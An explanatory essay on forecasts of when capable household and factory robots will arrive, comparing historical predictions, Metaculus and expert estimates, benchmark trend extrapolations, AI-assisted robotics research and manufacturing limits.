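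Earlier forecasters also said that what robots lacked was about to arrive. Moravec thought it was computing power, which did arrive, but the robots he expected didn't follow. The argument is stronger now because it rests on tests of models controlling real robot arms, whereas Moravec had to guess what faster computers would make possible. It's strongest for jobs that robot arms could already do when a person controlled them.

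### The forecasts people remember

The famous forecasts may also be unusually bad. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, an AI pioneer at MIT, as saying that a machine able to "grease a car" and "play office politics" was three to eight years away. Minsky denied saying it. Muehlhauser found that most early AI researchers published nothing about timing, and that sceptics may have had less reason to write than optimists.

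Simon's optimism was a minority view among experts by 1972, when researchers asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would reach adult human intelligence. Only 27% said within 20 years, while 42% said it would take more than 50, which means after 2022. The question was about computers rather than robots. John McCarthy, another founder of the field, said in 1978 that domestic robots were "anywhere from five to 500 years away". That range is hard to fault, but it is too wide to help anyone plan a factory.

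Another bias would remain even with better record-keeping. Suppose that in 1976 ten people guessed when a robot would be able to do most household chores, and that their guesses were ten years apart, from 1986 to 2076. At the end of 2026, we can check only the first five guesses, and all of them were too early. If the robot arrives in 2031, five guesses will have been too early and five too late.

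A forecast of something that hasn't happened yet can only be too early or not yet due. Forecasts of things that have happened are a fairer test, and they have been wrong in both directions. Simon's forecast for chess was 30 years too early, but Moravec's date for robot vacuums was about three years too late, Steinhardt's forecasters were three years too late on mathematics, and Brooks was at least several years too late on taxis. These are too few cases to justify a rule such as "double every estimate".

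Selection doesn't excuse everyone, though. Moravec's date for a robot that could do chores slipped twice in about ten years, and Musk missed a target that was less than a year away. Both had good reasons to expect progress on one part of the problem, and assumed that the rest would advance as quickly. Moravec was right about the price of computing, which he could plot on a graph, but he had no similar way to project what robots would do with it, and he got that wrong.

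## When do forecasters expect capable robots, and why do they disagree?

Current forecasts for capable robots range from a few months to several decades. Caixin Global (2026) reported in March that experts' estimates of when humanoids would reach a mass market ranged from about two years to ten. Forecasts differ partly because people are predicting different events. For example, a robot that will attempt any chore could arrive years before one that a family would trust to use a hot stove unsupervised.

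### Robots that attempt whatever you ask

The earliest dates mostly concern benchmark competence, and many come from people who sell robots or the software for them. Gao Yang, chief scientist of Spirit AI, a Chinese company that develops robot "brains", expects humanoids to complete most general-purpose tasks from spoken instructions as soon as 2027, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese 'robot brain' startup sees ChatGPT-style breakthrough as soon as next year* (2026). In the quoted remarks, however, Gao predicts only that by the middle of that year a person will be able to talk to a robot, which will carry out "a series of reasonable physical actions to attempt the task". A robot could meet that standard without completing the task.

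Gao expects factories to start using such robots within one to two years, and shops and other services to use them for simple jobs after that. Gao called homes "far harder than both" and gave no date for them. Spirit AI's robots succeed at 90% of simple tasks in living rooms arranged for them, but still struggle to unscrew bottle caps. The company has raised more than $670 million, so Gao has a reason to be optimistic in public. Investors would presumably like to hear that homes are close too, so the warning about homes is more believable than the 2027 date.

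Wang Xingxing of Unitree thinks robots could tidy a room on command by the end of 2026 or in 2027 if progress is fast. 数智前线 also reports that he predicts GPT-7, which he expects next year, may solve the problem of robot intelligence outright. Wang gave no success rate, so it is unclear whether a single filmed success would meet his room-tidying forecast.

Others in the industry are more cautious about when robots will do useful work. Wang Xiaogang, who chairs the Chinese company ACE Robotics, told Caixin that he expected a tipping point by 2027. His company later helped run the October study of GPT-6-Astra, which concluded that the model could do physical tasks but was clearly not yet practical in real surroundings. Jia Peng, who co-founded another Chinese robotics company, was impressed by Astra's understanding of space but expects robots to take another three to five years to become productive.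 He is waiting for a "Claude Code moment", after Anthropic's programming tool, rather than a "ChatGPT moment".

AI researcher Ege Erdil has made a prediction that will be easier to check. He expects AI to control robots well enough in 2027 to do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Dyna's napkin-folding robot, trained for that one job, is already fairly close to human speed, but Astra once took over three hours to fold a single cloth.

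### Household robots in the 2030s

Forecasts for robots that work reliably in unfamiliar places are later. Many come from Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from large numbers of volunteers and scores them afterwards. In October 2025, its forecasters expected a reliable general household robot in August 2032, with a range from April 2029 to June 2038. Metaculus' *When will there be a robot available for sale* (2024) gave an estimate of July 2041 for a robot that can reliably and safely change a baby's nappy without help.

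The nine-year gap between the household and nappy estimates is plausible. A baby wriggles and has soft skin, and no parent would accept an injury in one nappy change out of a hundred. But only 53 people answered the household question and 18 the nappy question. Both estimates also predate Astra, so they would probably be earlier now.

Another test requires a robot to make coffee without any mistakes in three unfamiliar places, each as complex as an ordinary home. Gunz (2026), who works for an investment firm, reports in *The robot coffee test* that experts' median estimate for when a robot will pass is 2034, but doesn't identify the experts. Passing would be good evidence that a robot can cope with unfamiliar kitchens, but weak evidence that it is reliable. A robot that makes coffee correctly 79% of the time has about an even chance of getting all three cups right (0.79³ ≈ 0.5). At one cup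 a day, it would get about six wrong a month.

Robots may be able to do some office work sooner. In June 2026, Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* had an estimate of August 2030, from 19 forecasters. They said the need for millimetre precision with several parts at once could delay this, while standardised components, which vary less than the contents of a kitchen drawer, could speed it up.

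Rodney Brooks, whose own company makes wheeled robots, is much more pessimistic about humanoids. He wrote in September 2025 that over the next 15 years "a lot of money will have disappeared" in attempts to get useful performance from today's designs, and that people will mostly have forgotten those designs. According to Deccan Herald, he still expects robots to work alongside people someday. He thinks they will have wheels and several arms, and that people may call them humanoids, but that they probably won't be general-purpose. His forecast conflicts less with the Metaculus date than it seems to, because it is about today's humanoids and could come true even if wheeled machines were doing most of the world's housework by 2040.

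### Cheap robots and cheap work

Forecasters have become much more confident that capable robots will soon be affordable. In October 2025, Metaculus (2024) showed a 45% chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn new tasks from video would sell for less than $20,000 before 2030. By July 2026, the estimate in *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning …* had risen to 74%, based on 112 forecasters. Astra came out two months later, so it can't explain the rise.

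Unitree already sells a humanoid for under $5,000, but the robot can't clean a kitchen. Daniela Rus said she could supply a robot that washes dishes or folds clothes, but that it might cost half a million dollars, according to the World Economic Forum's *'The hardest advances in robotics are behind us'* (2026). At that price, a robot that replaced the $175-a-week cleaner in the earlier calculations would take 55 years to pay for itself.

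Computing can also cost more than the job is worth. In an example from 数智前线, Astra took more than four hours to put a pen into a pen holder, at a cost of $55. A person paid $30 an hour does it in about five seconds, for four cents. To match that, the price of computing would have to fall about 1,300-fold, which would take a little over ten years if it halved every year, or about three if it fell tenfold every year. This was an unusually bad case, but it shows why people who agree about what models can do may still disagree about when anyone will pay for it.

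### Three million robots or three billion

In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters expected people to buy 3.47 million humanoid robots for their homes before 2030. That would be far more than are sold today, but fewer than one household in 500 worldwide would have one.

Bank of America has forecast three billion humanoids by 2060, according to Fortune (2026). Going from 100,000 robots to three billion would take about 15 doublings, or one every 2.3 years until 2060, which is fairly slow growth. Binder's industrial explosion would be at least twice as fast in its early years if the economy reinvested everything. The bank acknowledges that technology, regulation and economics could be obstacles. It also has a financial interest in the forecast, because banks earn money by raising capital for growing industries.

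Forecasts of jobs lost to robots also depend on production. In Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers*, forecasters predict how employment in those jobs will change by 2027, 2030 and 2035. Ľuboš Saloky, one of the site's professional forecasters, considers humanoids experimental because of their cost, low speed and poor dexterity, though he sees almost unlimited potential once they mature. Yann Rivière, who also co-wrote Epoch AI's study of robot production, points out that eliminating seven million jobs would take a lot of robots. If factories made three million humanoids a year and each replaced one worker, eliminating those jobs would take the world's entire output for more than two years.

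Brooks expects robots to take even longer to change the whole economy, arguing that technologies such as domestic electricity, air transport and shipping containers each took over 50 years of continuous large-scale use to reshape it. But people had to install those technologies, and robots might eventually install one another.

### Forecasts that leave out the body

Some of the best-known AI forecasts don't cover robots. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records. Its spring 2026 survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that costs no more than five times as much as human labour and outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system could meet this definition without being able to do any physical work.

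The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median date for AGI of 2050 from experts and 2047 from superforecasters. These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which both groups considered 80% likely. Without that assumption, the experts' probability that AGI will have arrived is about 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and reaches 50% around 2057.

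The panel may be underestimating how fast AI improves. Its median expert expected the best model to complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80% success by the end of 2026. A model reached 3.1 hours while the survey was still open. That result covers only software, so it doesn't show whether the experts also underestimate progress on physical skills. The experts are also far from certain of their own forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that experts' uncertainty about their own answers accounted for roughly half of the variation in forecasts in the panel's first survey, and disagreement between experts accounted for the other half.

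An older survey shows how much the wording of a question can matter. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of *full automation of labour* only by 2116. Full automation meant that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that were better and cheaper at every task could also do every occupation, and the 69-year gap can't be a considered view of how robots will develop. It probably arose because different researchers answered the two questions, and "every occupation" made them think of harder cases.

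Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, 13 years after he expects robots to fold laundry at human speed. His opponent in the November debate, Daniel Kokotajlo, expects superintelligence in 2027. Kokotajlo is at the AI Futures Project, which writes detailed scenarios of AI progress. They disagreed mainly about whether an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own development, will make AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put the chance at around 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%. Even a superintelligent AI would at first have only the robots that factories had already built.

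| Kind of arrival | What would happen | When | Who expects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark competence | A machine builds with LEGO as well as a kindergartner | March 2027 | Metaculus, October 2025 |
| Benchmark competence | Robots make reasonable attempts at spoken requests | Mid-2027 | Gao |
| Benchmark competence | AI-controlled robots fold laundry at human speed | 2027 | Erdil |
| Reliable work in unfamiliar places | A general household robot | August 2032 | Metaculus, October 2025 |
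| Reliable work in unfamiliar places | Coffee in three strange kitchens | 2034 | Experts cited by Gunz |
| Affordable work | A robot under $20,000 learns from video | Before 2030 (74% chance) | Metaculus, July 2026 |
| Wide use | Three billion humanoids | 2060 | Bank of America |
| Every occupation | Full automation of labour | 2040 | Erdil |

The forecasts differ less when they are sorted by the milestone they predict. Most dates for benchmark competence fall in 2027, and those for a dependable household robot fall in the early 2030s.

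### Where Ember-0 would go if the trend continued

One way to check these dates is to extend a recent trend. On Ember-0, the test of a physical two-armed robot, GPT-6-Astra succeeded in 19.6% of attempts, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2%. A straight line through these percentages would pass 100% in less than six months, which is impossible. Forecasters avoid this by extending the trend in the *odds*, the number of successes for each failure, which can rise without limit as the success rate approaches 100%.

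A success rate of 19.6% means 0.24 successes per failure, and 41.2% means 0.70, so the odds rose 2.87-fold in two months. If they keep rising at that pace, then after *t* months

odds = 0.70 × 2.87<sup>*t*/2</sup>.

The logarithm of the odds then rises in a straight line, so this is called extrapolating on a log-odds scale.

| Success rate | Successes per failure | Months after November 2026 | Date |
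|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 4.8 | April 2027 |
| 99% | 99 | 9.4 | September 2027 |
| 99.9% | 999 | 13.8 | January 2028 |

XDOF, which runs the test, also expects models to reach the test's ceiling before long, according to 量子位. But two scores can't establish a trend, since a line fits any two points. Chance errors in the scores alone make the dates uncertain. If each score were off by four percentage points in the direction that exaggerates progress, models would be about eight months away from 90% and sixteen from 99%. If the errors went the other way, those times would fall to about three and six months.

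The result also depends heavily on one task. The success rate for picking up bread with tongs rose from 10% to 90%, which by itself added five points to the average. Without that task, the same calculation gives six months to reach 90% and nearly twelve to reach 99%. A single difficult task can also keep the average below 99%. A robot that did fifteen of the tasks perfectly but succeeded at the sixteenth only 80% of the time would score 98.75%.

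A third score would help show whether November's jump was part of a steady trend. The formula predicts about 67% in January 2027, so a score near 45% then would suggest that the jump was a single large improvement.

Even a score of 99% wouldn't show that a robot can work reliably in unfamiliar places, because the tasks are short and every robot works at the same kind of station. The models are also slow. The average wait fell from 15 seconds to 10.1 between the two versions. If it keeps falling at the same percentage rate, it will reach one second in another year and a tenth of a second in nearly two years. A robot could therefore succeed at almost every Ember-0 task in 2027 and still be too slow to catch a falling glass.

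### Will general models keep improving at robotics?

People who expect capable robots soon tend to think that each new language model will make robots better. The results since September support this view, and have moved forecasts earlier more than any other evidence in 2026. Some people in the industry also argue that Astra's weaknesses are temporary, because nobody optimised it for physical work and future models can train on recordings of physical contact.

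Zhu Zheng, a co-founder of a Chinese company that builds world models for robots, said in September that companies like his had only one or two years to establish themselves and that language-model companies might well swallow them. His forecast is more credible than most because it goes against his financial interest.

There are two reasons not to move the dates too far. Playground's analysis suggests that OpenAI may have trained GPT-6.2 Astra specifically for robots, so some of the improvement could be a one-off gain. The largest gains have also been on tasks where a robot can wait for the model. A model that solves the same task in ten seconds instead of an hour would justify earlier dates for kitchens and factories too.

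### AI that does robotics research

AI can also make capable robots arrive sooner by helping engineers develop them. To teach a robot a new skill, an engineer may have to build a simulation, write a reward for good behaviour, label recordings, train a policy and study its mistakes. AI agents now do part of each of these tasks.

Zhu Wentao, a professor at the Eastern Institute of Technology in Ningbo, described a student who gave Astra a single instruction. Astra then worked in a simulator for a day and a half and trained a policy that made a robot hand spin a pen. Astra struggles to turn an object within a robot hand when it controls the fingers itself. A slow model can get around this limit by training a fast policy, at least for skills that a simulator represents well.

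Nvidia used several AI models to develop Microduck, a small robot that walks over ramps and steps. According to 智东西, a person set the goal, two models planned the work, and Astra used design software to make the ramps and obstacles. The robot then practised in 4,096 simulations at once. If each ran at normal speed, an hour of training would provide 171 days of practice. Nvidia sells the chips and tools for this kind of research, so it has an interest in making the research look easy.

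The price of labelling data has fallen sharply too. Nvidia estimated that Astra, at its highest reasoning setting, would cost about $88.50 to label an hour of robot video. Flora, a specialised system that Nvidia released in October for research use, would cost about 72 cents and could label 200,000 hours a day. The two estimates aren't perfectly comparable. At Flora's price, labelling would add only 2% to 5% to the cost of collecting human video.

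How much this speeds up the whole field depends on how much of the work AI can't speed up. Suppose a skill takes 100 days to develop, with 60 spent on programming, simulation and labelling and 40 on trials with physical robots. If AI makes the first part ten times faster, the project still takes 46 days. Even if that part took no time, the project would take 40 days, so development would be at most 2.5 times as fast. A company could also shorten the trials by buying more robots. With four times as many, the trials would take 10 days, and the whole project would take 16 if the first part took six.

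AI-assisted research therefore makes earlier dates more likely, especially for walking and for work with rigid objects. It helps less with durability, because a company has to run some robot hands for six months to learn whether they survive six months of work. The argument between Erdil and Kokotajlo matters here because if AI becomes better than any human expert before 2029, it might find ways to learn more from each physical trial, in which case most of the dates in the table would be too late.

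### How much dexterity is enough?

Brooks is convinced that humanoids won't match the dexterity of human hands. Pras Velagapudi, the chief technology officer of Agility Robotics, agrees with many of his points but denies that a general-purpose robot needs that much dexterity to be valuable. Each has a product that fits his view, and Agility's is a humanoid that moves storage bins. They could both be right, because a robot with clumsy hands might do most of the work in a warehouse but very little in a nursing home.

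A similar disagreement came up in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*. One participant said that if AI becomes good enough to operate today's robot bodies, the remaining question is how many of them there are. Another replied that the humanoids on sale are far worse than people at handling objects, so better AI wouldn't be enough.

On balance, the evidence about physical contact still favours later dates for repairs, cooking and personal care. Astra failed every attempt to insert a plug, and Gao says simulators handle rigid objects well but still have trouble with flexible cables. But the case for long delays has weakened. When Tsinghua researchers gave Astra pictures from touch sensors, it beat the best specialised models by 22.9 percentage points on one touch benchmark and 13.1 on another. If results like that carry over to ordinary homes, forecasts such as 2041 for changing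 a nappy may be too pessimistic.

### From 90% to 99.9%

Optimists and pessimists also disagree about how long it takes to get from a robot that usually works to one that almost always does. On Ember-0's trend, each tenfold cut in the failure rate would take a little over four months, whether from 10% to 1% or from 1% to 0.1%. In practice, each cut may take longer than the last, because rare failures are harder to find. Engineers would see about ten failures in 100 chores from a robot that fails once in ten, but would need 10,000 chores to see as many from one that fails once in 1,000. They can keep up the pace only if the number of robots at work also grows quickly.

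Kepler, a Chinese maker of humanoids, says its robots complete more than 95% of typical jobs loading and unloading machine tools. At 95%, a robot that does one job every five minutes would fail at about five of the 96 jobs in an eight-hour shift. At 99.9%, it would fail about once every ten shifts. A factory might accept the lower rate if a technician is nearby, but it would need the higher rate to run unattended at night.

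This is a good reason to expect robots to work unattended later than a benchmark trend suggests, but it matters much less for chores such as folding towels. Driverless cars also took years to get from the first impressive rides to Waymo's public service.

### Can factories keep up?

Manufacturing hardly affects when the first capable robot arrives, but it limits how soon many people can have one. Denain and Rivière found that humanoid production had been doubling every six months. Extending that trend gives about 75 million humanoids in 2031. They don't trust that result, because the trend starts from a tiny number and most buyers so far have wanted robots for research or publicity.

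They also estimated that making ten million humanoids a year would require about 110 million square feet of factory space, roughly 20 times that of Tesla's plant in Texas. Building the factories would take about 40,000 workers, and running them would take another 40,000 to 120,000. American carmakers can convert an existing plant in six to ten months, much faster than building a new one. All of this looks possible for an industry with unlimited demand, but it would take years.

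More complex hands would make gear supply a tighter limit on robot production. Denain and Rivière estimate that current gear production could supply about 500,000 humanoids a year, assuming fairly simple hands. Tesla's latest design has roughly 50 actuators, or powered joints, in each hand, and they think hands this complex could triple the number of gears each robot needs. If every type of gear were affected equally, the same supply would be enough for only about 170,000 robots a year. Using more complex hands to improve dexterity could therefore bring forward the first robot that can change a nappy but delay the year when most families could buy one.
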